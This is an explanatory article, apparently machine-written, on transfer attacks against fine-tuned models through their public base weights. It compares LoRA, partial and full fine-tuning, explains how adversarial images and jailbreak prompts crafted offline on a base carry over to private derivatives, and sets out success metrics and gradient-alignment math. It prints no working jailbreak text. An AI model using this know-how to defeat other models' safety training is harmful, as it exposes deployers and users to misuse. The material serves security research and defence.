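# Fine-tuned models attacked through their public base: how adapters, partial fine-tuning and full fine-tuning compare

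## What does it mean to attack a fine-tuned model through its public base?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that already works, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *base* is the network that fine-tuning starts from, and in the cases that matter here anyone can download its weights. The *derivative* is the network that comes out, and its owner keeps its weights private. The difference between the two sets of weights is the *delta*:

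derivative weights = base weights + delta

An outsider already has the first term on the right, the base's weights. The most direct way to find an input that breaks a model is to compute with its weights, so an attacker who lacks the derivative's weights can find an input that breaks the base and send it to the derivative. This is a *transfer attack*. It works only to the extent that the delta has left the weakness in place. Some deltas come from long retraining of every weight, and others from an add-on that is tiny compared with the model. The worry is that, for an attacker, a derivative with a tiny delta is nearly the same as the base.

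### Public weights, private deltas

Few firms can afford to train a large model from scratch, and they increasingly don't need to. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report to warn about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. The committees found that companies were adopting these models because of their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance.

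According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of the customised models summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. Airbnb has paid the models' developers nothing. The legal AI firm Harvey built its first in-house model on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as Chen (2026) reported in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. Cursor built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It first continued the base's pretraining on a large body of mostly code, then ran reinforcement learning that updated every weight.

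Composer 2 is thus a derivative with a large, expensive delta. At the opposite extreme, the owner leaves the base frozen and trains a secret adapter, a small set of added weights, most often using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The adapter is then the whole delta and the only part worth hiding. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) presents a service built around this arrangement. A cloud operator stores the public base and an encrypted adapter. The adapter's owner releases the decryption key only after checking evidence that the machine is running the approved software inside a protected region of memory, which the operator cannot read. The client makes the same check before sending a prompt. Another system the paper describes, LoRATEE, keeps only the adapter inside protected hardware and runs the base's computations on an ordinary, untrusted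 graphics processor.

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between public and secret in a protocol for training adapters on another party's private data. It treats the base weights, the training configuration and even the adapter's shape and placement as public. Only the values inside the adapter are secret, because they encode the provider's know-how.

These designs guard against theft, which is a real danger. *StolenLoRA* (2025) points out that a public base and a compact adapter leave a thief comparatively little to reconstruct. Xie and colleagues showed that one earlier training protocol reveals internal activations to the data owner, who can use those from a single batch of 32 examples to fit a copy that agrees with the original adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. A thief who succeeds has a working copy of the fine-tuned model and no longer needs the base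 as a stand-in.

A transfer attack, though, doesn't require access to the encrypted adapter. The attacker crafts an input on the public weights and submits it like any other user. The protected hardware then decrypts the adapter, runs the model and returns the output as designed. Hiding the base would help more. *LoREnc* (2026), a scheme for models that run on users' own devices, encrypts parts of the base as well as the adapter. This would deny the attacker the weights needed to craft the input, provided nobody could download the same base elsewhere.

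### What the attacker has and what the attacker lacks

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) gave an early description of the attack for image classifiers. The attacker crafts an input on the source model and sends it to the fine-tuned model, without querying the fine-tuned model beforehand. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the language-model version most explicitly. Its attacker has the base's weights and knows that the victim fine-tuned this base, but does not have the delta, the fine-tuning data, or the training procedure and its settings. The attacker also cannot test prompts on the fine-tuned model.

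In the literature, a *white-box* attacker has the target's weights, a *black-box* attacker can query the target and see its outputs, and a *no-box* attacker gets no feedback from the target. In the setting of Tan and colleagues, the attacker has white-box access to the base and no-box access to the derivative. The attacker can also fine-tune the base on unrelated data to make stand-in derivatives and test attacks on them.

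Papers differ slightly in what they assume about the attacker. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has the exact images the fine-tuned model will classify and can submit altered versions of them, but knows nothing about how the victim fine-tuned the model.

An attacker may not always know which base a model was built on. The makers of Composer 2 and Harvey's model have named theirs, but the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the use of Chinese open-weight models was hard to track. An attacker who can only guess can still prepare one attack for each plausible base, and can do all of that work offline, where the victim can't see it.

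A transfer attack exploits weaknesses that nobody planted. This distinguishes it from attacks that use poisoned or backdoored bases, where the attacker tampers with the weights before the victim fine-tunes them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys those attacks.

### Altered images and jailbreak prompts

For vision models, the attack is a perturbation, a change to an image that a person would barely notice but that makes the model misclassify it. Researchers limit the size of the change with a pixel budget, written ε. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) uses a budget of 8/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Zheng and colleagues allow 10/255, which is 25% larger, so success rates from the two papers are not directly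 comparable.

The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that most increases the model's error, and moves each pixel a small step that way. Any pixel that has strayed outside the budget goes back to its edge, and the attacker repeats the process:

x(t+1) = clip_ε [ x(t) + η · sign(∇L(x(t))) ]

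Here x(t) is the image after t steps, η is the step size, and L is the error the attacker wants to raise. Pulfer and colleagues take 50 steps, while Zhang and colleagues use an older method that takes one large step.

In a transfer attack, the gradient comes from the base, which may not have been trained for the derivative's task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a base that sorts images into 1,000 categories and a derivative that sorts them into ten, so an error on one has no clear counterpart on the other. They fine-tuned the same base on a second dataset whose ten labels match the derivative's, then crafted the attack on the resulting model. Later papers mostly don't use labels. Zheng and colleagues alter the image to push the base's internal activations as far as they can from its activations on the original, and the label-free attack of Pulfer and colleagues does the same. The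 aim is to cause errors in any classifier that uses those activations, whatever its categories are.

For language models, the attack is a jailbreak prompt, which is text that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. A second model usually judges whether the reply is harmful. Jailbreaks make sense only against a model that refuses some requests, so the "pretrained" models in Tan and colleagues' experiments are chat models such as Llama-2-7b-chat, which had already gone through safety training before release. For language models, "base" therefore generally means a public chat model rather than one that has only been pretrained.

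### Counting successes

The simplest measure for images is accuracy under attack, the share of altered images that the derivative still classifies correctly. Zheng and colleagues define the attack success rate as the fine-tuned model's error rate over the whole test set, or 100% minus accuracy under attack. This rate includes errors the model would make without an attack. A derivative that misclassifies 30% of unaltered photographs therefore has an attack success rate of 30% before any attack. If two fine-tuning methods yield models with different accuracy on unaltered images, part of the gap in their scores may have nothing to do with the attack.

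One remedy is to attack only the images that the model gets right to begin with. Another is to measure the damage from the clean score downwards. Pulfer and colleagues do this with what they call relative efficiency:

relative efficiency = 100 × (score under attack − clean score) / (score under reference attack − clean score)

An attack's relative efficiency is the accuracy drop it causes as a share of the drop caused by an attack tailored to the task. In one test, the tailored attack cut accuracy from 96.3% to zero and a label-free attack cut it to 7.9%, so the label-free attack had a relative efficiency of 92%.

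For a language model, the equivalent of an ordinary error is complying with a harmful request that contains no jailbreak. Li, Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a derivative may make this error on some requests. If a jailbreak is added to one of those requests, the attack will look successful even though the jailbreak had no effect. The control is to test the derivative on the same requests without the jailbreak.

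Tan and colleagues use a stricter measure, the transfer success rate. It is the number of prompts that work on both the base and the derivative, divided by the number of all prompts tried, including those that worked on neither. This rate can never exceed the attack's success rate on the base, so a low rate may reflect a weak attack more than the derivative's resistance. A prompt that fails on the base but works on the derivative doesn't count as a success, although the derivative's owner would care about it.

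The most useful measure of what fine-tuning changed is *retained success*, which is the attack's success rate on the derivative divided by its success rate on the base, with the same inputs and the same way of counting. A value of 100% means that fine-tuning made no difference to the overall rate. The value can exceed 100% if the derivative is easier to break than the base. The ratio becomes erratic when the attack hardly works on the base, because a change from two successes to three gives 150%.

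An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose an attacker crafts 100 prompts on each of two bases and sends each set to one derivative of that base, P for the first and Q for the second. The last column shows the results of a separate white-box attack crafted on each derivative's own weights.

| Derivative | Success on its base | Same prompts on the derivative | Retained success | White-box success on the derivative |
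|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Q | 40% | 36% | 90% | 95% |

P is more exposed by plain attack success, at 45% against Q's 36%, but Q is more exposed by retained success, because its fine-tuning left the attack almost untouched while P's cut its success in half. Both readings are correct. P's operator needs to know that 45 in 100 prompts get through, but that figure would mislead anyone comparing fine-tuning methods, because most of it comes from the weakness of P's base. Dividing by the base's success rate doesn't change the ranking when all the derivatives share one base and face the same inputs. It matters when the bases or attacks differ, as they do in nearly every comparison across papers.

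### Three numbers for a fair comparison

Calculating retained success requires the same attack's scores on the base and on the derivative. An image base often has no classifier to fool, so Pulfer and colleagues train a simple one on top of the frozen base and use the combination as the untuned model.

The third number is the success rate of a white-box attack on the derivative itself, and the last column of the table shows what it adds. An attacker who has P's weights succeeds on only half of the prompts, so the 45% reached through the public base is nearly as high as a white-box attack gets. P's low retained success means that it became harder to break in general. A white-box attack on Q succeeds on 95% of prompts, and an attack from the base succeeds on well under half as many. Hiding the delta therefore protects Q a good deal but P hardly at all, which is nearly the opposite of what retained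 success alone would suggest.

Zhang and colleagues saw the need for this early. They noticed that fine-tuning alters a model's resistance to white-box attacks too, and argued that comparing raw accuracies may then be unfair. Their measure compares the derivative's accuracy under the transferred attack, a_b, with its accuracy under a white-box attack, a_w:

γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

A γ near zero means that attacking through the base worked about as well as attacking with the derivative's own weights would have. The formula suits the mild single-step attack that they used. Stronger attacks can push a_w to zero or close to it, which leaves γ undefined or very large, so listing the two results side by side is safer. Tan and colleagues do this for white-box attacks on the derivatives and transferred attacks.

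In that listing, the transfer attack they designed beats both white-box attacks on four of their eight base models. A white-box score therefore marks the upper limit of what an attacker could achieve only if the white-box attack is a good one.

A careful experiment also tests the derivative against attacks crafted on an unrelated model. Zhang and colleagues used attacks from networks trained independently from scratch, and Tan and colleagues used prompts crafted on other companies' models. Some prompts break almost any chat model, and without this control their success would be mistaken for a weakness that the derivative inherited from its base.

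## How do fine-tuning methods differ in what they change, and by how much?

Most of the models in this literature are transformers, stacks of near-identical layers. Each layer has an attention block, which passes information between the patches of an image or the words of a text, and an MLP block, which processes each patch or word on its own. Nearly all the weights are in large matrices inside these blocks. Fine-tuning methods differ in which of these matrices they change and what kinds of change they allow.

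### What each method trains

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so the delta file can be as large as the base. Partial fine-tuning freezes some layers, usually the early ones, so their delta is zero. At the extreme, it freezes the whole base and trains only a new head, the final part of the model, which converts internal activations into the labels of the new task.

Parameter-efficient methods also freeze the base's matrices. An inserted adapter is a small network placed between existing parts of a layer. It reduces the activations from, say, 768 numbers to eight, applies a nonlinear function and expands them back to 768. Prompt tuning adds trained vectors to the start of the input, where they act like extra words but need not match any real ones. Bias tuning trains only the biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. LoRA adds a trained low-rank matrix to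 some of the base's matrices.

The counts below come from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced that method, except the count for the new head, which comes from *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (Ruan, Gao and colleagues, 2024).

| Method | What training changes | Trained weights in one example | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
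| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 175 billion (GPT-3) | 100% |
| Partial fine-tuning | The last two layers | 25.2 million (GPT-2 medium) | 7% |
| New head | A new final classifier | 0.04 million (ViT-Base) | 0.05% |
| Inserted adapters | Small networks added inside each layer | 7.1 million (GPT-3) | 0.004% |
| LoRA | Low-rank additions to chosen matrices | 4.7 million (GPT-3) | 0.003% |
| Bias tuning | Biases only | 14.2 million (GPT-3) | 0.008% |
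| Prompt tuning | Extra vectors in the input | 3.2 million (GPT-3) | 0.002% |

Training a new head, an inserted adapter or a prompt adds weights that the base doesn't have and leaves the base's own weights unchanged. The weights that the fine-tuned model shares with its base are therefore identical, even if the two models behave very differently. Weight distance is only informative for methods that change the base's existing weights, which include LoRA once the product of its low-rank matrices has been added to those weights.

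The table omits preference tuning and reinforcement learning because they are defined by their training signal. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers when they score well. Both usually follow a supervised stage, and either can train all the weights or only an adapter.

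### The LoRA formula

LoRA replaces a matrix W of the base with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

W is a d × k matrix that stays frozen. Training adjusts only B, which is d × r, and A, which is r × k. The number r, called the rank, is typically between 8 and 64 and caps the rank of the product BA. The constant α scales the product, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. A starts random and B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base. Afterwards the owner can add the product into W permanently or keep it separate, as the encrypted-adapter services do.

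For square matrices, where d and k both equal the width of the model, the count is

trained weights = 2 × adapted matrices × width × r

Hu and colleagues mostly adapted two of the four attention matrices in each layer, the query and value matrices. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 12 layers and a width of 768, which makes 24 adapted matrices. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which makes 64. At rank 8:

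ViT-Base: 2 × 24 × 768 × 8 = 294,912, about 0.3% of the model

Llama-2-7B: 2 × 64 × 4,096 × 8 = 4,194,304, about 0.06% of the model

The share falls as models get wider, because a square matrix has width² weights and LoRA trains only 2 × r × width. Published counts don't always follow this formula. Ruan and colleagues list 0.15 million trainable parameters for rank 8 on ViT-Base, half the figure above. That would be the right count if they adapted one matrix per layer, instead of the two in their equations.

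LoRA adapters can also be much larger. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), adapting every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B means training about 3 million weights at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256. The rank-256 adapter is nearly 9% of the size of the model.

These are counts of trained weights, but many more weights can change, because adding BA to W can alter practically every entry of W. In ViT-Base, the 294,912 trained numbers change 24 matrices of 589,824 entries each, or 14.2 million weights. That is about 16% of the model, and the share for Llama-2-7B is also about 16%.

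### Five properties of a delta

It is easy to slide from "LoRA trains few weights" to "LoRA changes the model little". Five properties of a delta need separating:

- the number of trained weights
- the norm, which is the overall size of the change
- the rank, which is the number of independent directions in which it acts
- the location, meaning which layers and matrices it affects
- the effect on the model's outputs

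Two possible changes to a 4 × 4 matrix show how the first three can come apart:

```
      2 2 2 2            1 0 0 0
D₁ =  2 2 2 2      D₂ =  0 1 0 0
      2 2 2 2            0 0 1 0
      2 2 2 2            0 0 0 1
```

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is 8 for D₁ and 2 for D₂. D₁ has rank one because all its rows are the same, so LoRA could produce it from one column of 2s and one row of 1s. D₂ has full rank, though it changes only four of the 16 entries. The rank-one change is therefore four times as large as the full-rank one.

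The effect on outputs also depends on the input, and even a large delta can leave the outputs for some inputs unchanged. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), D₁ shifts every output by 8 and D₂ shifts every output by 1. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), D₁ has no effect because the positive and negative entries cancel, while D₂ still shifts every output by 1, up or down.

Real adapters show the same mismatch between the number of trained weights and the norm of the change. Hu and colleagues measured a query matrix in GPT-3 whose norm was 61.95. A rank-4 adapter's change to that matrix had a norm of 6.91, or 11% of the original. A rank-64 adapter trained 16 times as many weights, but its change had a norm of 3.57, or 6%.

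The rank-4 adapter made a change with a norm of 6.91 in four directions where the base's matrix had a norm of only 0.32. The base's matrix had a norm of 21.67 in its own four strongest directions.

### Full fine-tuning spreads its change and LoRA concentrates it

The studies in the rest of this section measured weights and task performance, but did not test whether attacks transfer from the base model. Their results can therefore show how fine-tuned models differ from their base, but not how vulnerable each one is to such attacks.

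The main tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by strength. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) applied it to copies of Llama-2-7B that they had fully fine-tuned on up to 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of Python code. They counted the pieces needed to account for 90% of the variance in each delta. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, the count was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it rose with further training. Deltas had higher rank in MLP blocks than in attention blocks, and in the middle layers than in the first and last.

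High rank is weaker evidence of deep change than it seems, because Biderman and colleagues got similar spectra by adding a little random noise to a weight matrix. They also cautioned that they analyzed only continued pretraining on a large body of text, and that ordinary instruction tuning might produce lower ranks.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) partly fill that gap in *The Intruder Threshold*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same short supervised training with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. The full fine-tuning deltas spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions. These figures are participation ratios, which give more weight to strong directions, so they aren't comparable with Biderman and colleagues' counts. They do suggest that full fine-tuning deltas spread widely in short runs too.

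The rank of a LoRA update can't exceed the rank its owner chose. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping found that the update's stable rank is often far below that limit. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, so it falls towards one when a single direction dominates the update.

A concentrated change can reorganise a matrix in a way that a diffuse one doesn't. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the ten strongest directions of each fine-tuned matrix with all the directions of the base's matrix. Nearly all had a close match after full fine-tuning, but LoRA produced some that resembled nothing in the base, which the researchers named *intruder dimensions*. In Llama-2-7B, these appeared at ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2,048 adapter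 trained on mathematics had none and looked much like full fine-tuning.

Intruders also affect behaviour. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled them down after training, the model became much better at predicting its pretraining text and lost little performance on the new task. So LoRA changes a model in a different way from full fine-tuning, not just by a smaller amount.

Xie and Alanwar showed that intruders are less universal than this suggests. An intruder appears when the strongest piece of the delta exceeds a threshold, which they calculate from the base's matrix alone. Their formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold on 82% of the layers they scanned. Assigning every layer its adapter's median measured threshold did equally well, but that method needs the measurements first and can't rank the layers. The formula was good at identifying which layers of a finished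 adapter contained intruders.

The thresholds differ greatly between bases. With rank-256 adapters trained by one recipe, intruders appeared in 91% of Mistral-7B's layers, 8–17% of Qwen's and Llama's, and none of OLMo-2's. In the fully fine-tuned models, the strongest piece of the delta was typically below 1% of the threshold. Two owners who use identical LoRA settings on different bases can therefore get different kinds of delta.

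Xie and Alanwar also separated the effect of a change's norm from the effect of its location. They amplified the Mistral adapter in only some of the layers and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Amplifying the layers that the formula placed above the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while a change of equal total norm in the remaining layers raised it only to 39. These Mistral results, with the adapter at twice its trained strength, were the most extreme. In Qwen and Llama the damage differed by a factor of about 1.5, but weight distance alone would not have shown even that difference.

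### Reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights as they were

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but in practice some stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning and preference tuning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread over all the layers, and the deltas had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Like D₂, these deltas alter few entries but act in every direction.

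The number of weights that change seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues did supervised training on answers that the model itself had written, with the bad ones filtered out, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. Preference tuning on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged.

Later work has revised both the figures and the explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 0.00001. In their appendix, a stricter cutoff reduced the unchanged share of one model's weights from 80.8% to 52.5%. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that scales with the size of each weight. They found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged, but the range is much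 wider than first reported.

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format that can't record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% kept the same 16-bit value afterwards. The learning rates were so low that rounding erased most of the adjustments. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

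Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding fully explains the pattern, because the training software accumulates small changes at 32-bit precision, so these changes could eventually add up. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs from the same base, with different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.43 by chance, so something about the base influences which weights visibly change. Reinforcement learning also rotated the base's strongest directions less than supervised fine-tuning did.

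When a derivative is served in 16-bit form, its unchanged weights are identical to the base's, whatever the cause. A method that trains fewer parameters can therefore change more of the model. A rank-8 adapter for Llama-2-7B trains only 0.06% as many parameters as the model has, but can alter 16% of the model's weights. Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning trains every weight, but altered only about 8% of them in the least-changed model that Zhu and colleagues examined.

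The evidence is less settled on where in the model the changes occur. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly every layer, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that changes from both supervised and reinforcement training concentrate in the middle layers, and that supervised training also alters the output head substantially.

### Equal scores can come from very different deltas

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA matched full fine-tuning when the adapter covered all the layers, especially the MLP blocks, and had enough capacity for the amount of information in the training data. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

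Which blocks were adapted mattered more than how many weights were trained. Adapting only the attention blocks at rank 256 trained 250 million weights but did worse than adapting only the MLP blocks at rank 128, which trained 240 million.

A rank-1 adapter was enough for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines explain this by how little information the training supplies. If each attempt yields one bit, recording whether the answer was right, then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights to store them.

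This seems at odds with the near-full-rank deltas that Mukherjee and colleagues found, since 1 is the lowest rank a nonzero delta can have. The two studies used different models and data, but together they suggest that most of the directions in a full fine-tuning delta aren't needed for the task. Hu and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-3, where accuracy at writing database queries was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64.

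LoRA stops matching full fine-tuning when there is too much to learn. Biderman and colleagues trained models with both methods on 20 billion tokens of code. The fully fine-tuned model then solved 26.3% of the problems in a programming test, and the rank-256 LoRA model solved 22.4%. With a much smaller set of coding instructions, the two methods tied at just under 50%.

Although the LoRA and fully fine-tuned models tied on task accuracy, the LoRA model kept more of the base's ability on general tests of common sense and science. On mathematics, LoRA at the same rank forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found settings of α and the learning rate at which LoRA forgot more. Task accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far a derivative has moved from its base on inputs unlike its training data, such as most adversarial images and jailbreak prompts.

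## Why would an attack made on the base survive fine-tuning?

A transfer attack works if the delta leaves the model's response to the attacker's particular change to the input roughly intact, even if it alters much else. A first-order approximation, which treats the model as if it responded in proportion to any small change, can estimate how much of the attack remains.

### How a delta changes the gradient

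Let g0 be the base's input gradient. It has one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss (the model's error) rises as that pixel's value rises. The gradient depends on the weights, so fine-tuning changes it. For a small delta Δ, the derivative's gradient g1 is roughly

g1 ≈ g0 + M·Δ

M is a table of mixed second derivatives of the loss. Its entry for pixel i and weight j is the rate at which pixel i's gradient changes as weight j changes. Multiplying M by the delta sums the effects of all the weight changes to give the gradient shift. Weights that hardly affect the gradient for this image contribute little to the shift, however far fine-tuning moved them.

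The formula assumes that the model responds almost linearly to changes in its weights, and there is some reason to expect this of fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) proves, for a three-layer linear network, that a first-order expansion in the weights fails for pretraining but holds for fine-tuning. The terms the expansion omits grow with the square of the training signal, and that signal is small when the model can already nearly do the task. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on how far a fine-tuned model can be from its linear approximation. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports approximation errors between 0.0007 and 0.018 on two tasks for language models with 7 to 34 billion weights.

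However, these results concern how outputs change with the weights. Two functions can have nearly equal values but quite different slopes, so a small error in the outputs doesn't guarantee a small error in the input gradient.

### What the attacker still gets

The attacker has g0 but not g1, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of g0. To first order, the loss rises by these amounts:

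base: ε × (sum of the absolute entries of g0)

derivative, transferred attack: ε × g1·sign(g0)

derivative, white-box attack: ε × (sum of the absolute entries of g1)

Take an image with three pixels:

g0 = (3, −1, 2)

M·Δ = (−1, 2, 0)

g1 = (2, 1, 2)

The attacker raises the first and third pixels by ε and lowers the second by ε, which raises the base's loss by 6ε. The same change raises the fine-tuned model's loss by (2 − 1 + 2)ε = 3ε. A white-box attack on the fine-tuned model would raise its loss by 5ε, so the transferred attack achieves 60% of the largest possible increase.

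Only the change to the middle pixel now weakens the attack, because that pixel's gradient changed sign. The first pixel's gradient shrank by a third but kept its sign, so changing that pixel still helps the attacker. Compared with an attack computed on the fine-tuned model itself, each pixel whose gradient changes sign reduces the attack's effect by twice the size of its new gradient. A shift of a given size most easily reverses gradients that were weak on the base, and those pixels contributed little to the attack.

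The calculation is neater when the attacker's budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. The best attack on the base then moves straight along g0. The share of the possible rise that it achieves on the derivative is the cosine of the angle between g0 and g1, which is the standard measure of *gradient alignment*. If the gradient shift is a fraction ρ of g0's length, and ρ is below 1, then

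cos(g0, g1) ≥ √(1 − ρ²)

Drawing g0 and g1 as arrows from the same point shows why. The tip of g1 lies within a circle of radius ρ|g0| around the tip of g0, and the angle between the arrows is widest when g1 is tangent to that circle. If the shift from g0 to g1 is one-tenth as long as g0, the cosine of the angle is at least 0.995. The cosine is at least 0.87 for a shift half as long as g0, and at least 0.44 for one nine-tenths as long.

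The three-pixel example is a worst case. Its ρ is 0.60 and its cosine is 0.80, the minimum the formula allows. A Euclidean attack would keep 80% of its possible effect, while the sign attack keeps only 60%, so the bound doesn't carry over directly to attacks with a per-pixel budget.

The bound also gives no information once ρ reaches 1, although the attack may still transfer perfectly. For example, if fine-tuning doubled every entry of the gradient, both ρ and the cosine would be 1. ρ also differs from relative weight distance, because M magnifies some weight changes and nearly cancels others.

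### Does alignment predict transfer?

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the cosine from the same linear approximation, for any pair of models. They tested it on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines, training each source and target on separate sets of 5,900 images. Across pairs, the cosine measured on unaltered images had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of the target's error rate under the transferred attack to its error rate under a white-box attack. The correlation was 0.69 for detectors of Android malware, where the attacker adds features to a program.

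The experiment supports the formula, but none of these classifiers was a fine-tuned copy of another, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning changes the gradient's direction. It does suggest that a derivative starts out unusually well aligned with its base. Alignment averaged 0.65 between two neural networks with the same design but different training images, and only 0.14 between two lightly regularised linear classifiers. A derivative that keeps its base's output head starts with an alignment of exactly 1, and only the delta can lower it.

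Demontis and colleagues also found that a model with small input gradients is hard to attack, even for an attacker who has its weights. Fine-tuning can therefore make a transferred attack less successful by changing the gradient's direction or by reducing its size.

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, applied the first-order analysis directly to public bases and private derivatives. They fine-tuned four speech recognition models on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then crafted faint noise on the public versions. On average the noise raised the derivatives' word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. (This rate can exceed 100%, because it counts inserted words.)

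The defence experiments by Nafez and colleagues come closer to testing the mechanism than a correlation does. If the attack works because the derivative still responds in the direction of the base's gradient, then training away that response should stop it. They fine-tuned one model, Whisper-Medium, on Polish recordings that included noise crafted on the frozen base. The error rate under attack from the base was 22.4%, compared with 86.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Standard adversarial training, which is meant to reduce the response in every direction, lowered it only to 44.0%. But when the attacker used a stand-in model trained with the same defence as Whisper-Medium, the error rate rose from 22.4% to 57.6%, which suggests that the model still responded in other directions.

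*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of systems that detect faked images, also found that shared pretraining strongly affects how well attacks transfer. The effect was larger for one kind of attack than for others, which suggests that the degree of alignment between two models depends on the attack. This is an inference from success rates, since the study did not measure gradients directly.

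### Why stronger attacks tolerate larger deltas

An attack either succeeds or fails on any one image, even though alignment varies by degree. The *margin*, which is how far the attack pushes the base past the point of failure, links the two. For a classifier, the margin can be read from the logit gap, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong label. The model is right when the gap is positive.

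Suppose a strong attack lowers the base's gap to −4 and a weaker one lowers it only to −1. If fine-tuning raises the gap by 1.5 on both altered images, the fine-tuned model's gap is −2.5 on the first and +0.5 on the second, so it misclassifies only the first.

The shift isn't constant, because a larger perturbation lets the two models differ more. The three-pixel example shows this if its loss is the negative of the logit gap, as it is in Demontis and colleagues' two-class experiments. Say both models start with a gap of 5. Each unit of ε lowers it by 6 on the base and by 3 on the derivative.

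| ε | Gap on the base | Gap on the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −7 | −1 |

At ε = 1, the attack succeeds on the base but fails on the derivative. At ε = 2, it succeeds on both, although it is still only half as effective on the derivative. Retained success for this image rises from 0 to 100%, although the gradient alignment is the same. High retained success is poor evidence that fine-tuning left the gradients unchanged, because a large enough ε can make up for substantial misalignment.

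This is why Demontis and colleagues used the whole perturbation budget to make the source model as confidently wrong as possible, instead of stopping at the first error. In their digit experiments, attacks crafted on an unregularised neural network produced an average error rate on other models of 19% at a Euclidean budget of 1, 56% at a budget of 2 and 94% at a budget of 5.

But a bigger margin on the base doesn't always help. Zheng and colleagues note that strong attacks tend to overfit the source model, exploiting details of its loss that the target doesn't share. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starts. Raising the attack budget strengthened their attacks on the source classifiers without improving transfer. The extra margin helps only if it is built up in directions to which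 the fine-tuned model also responds.

### What low rank does and doesn't imply

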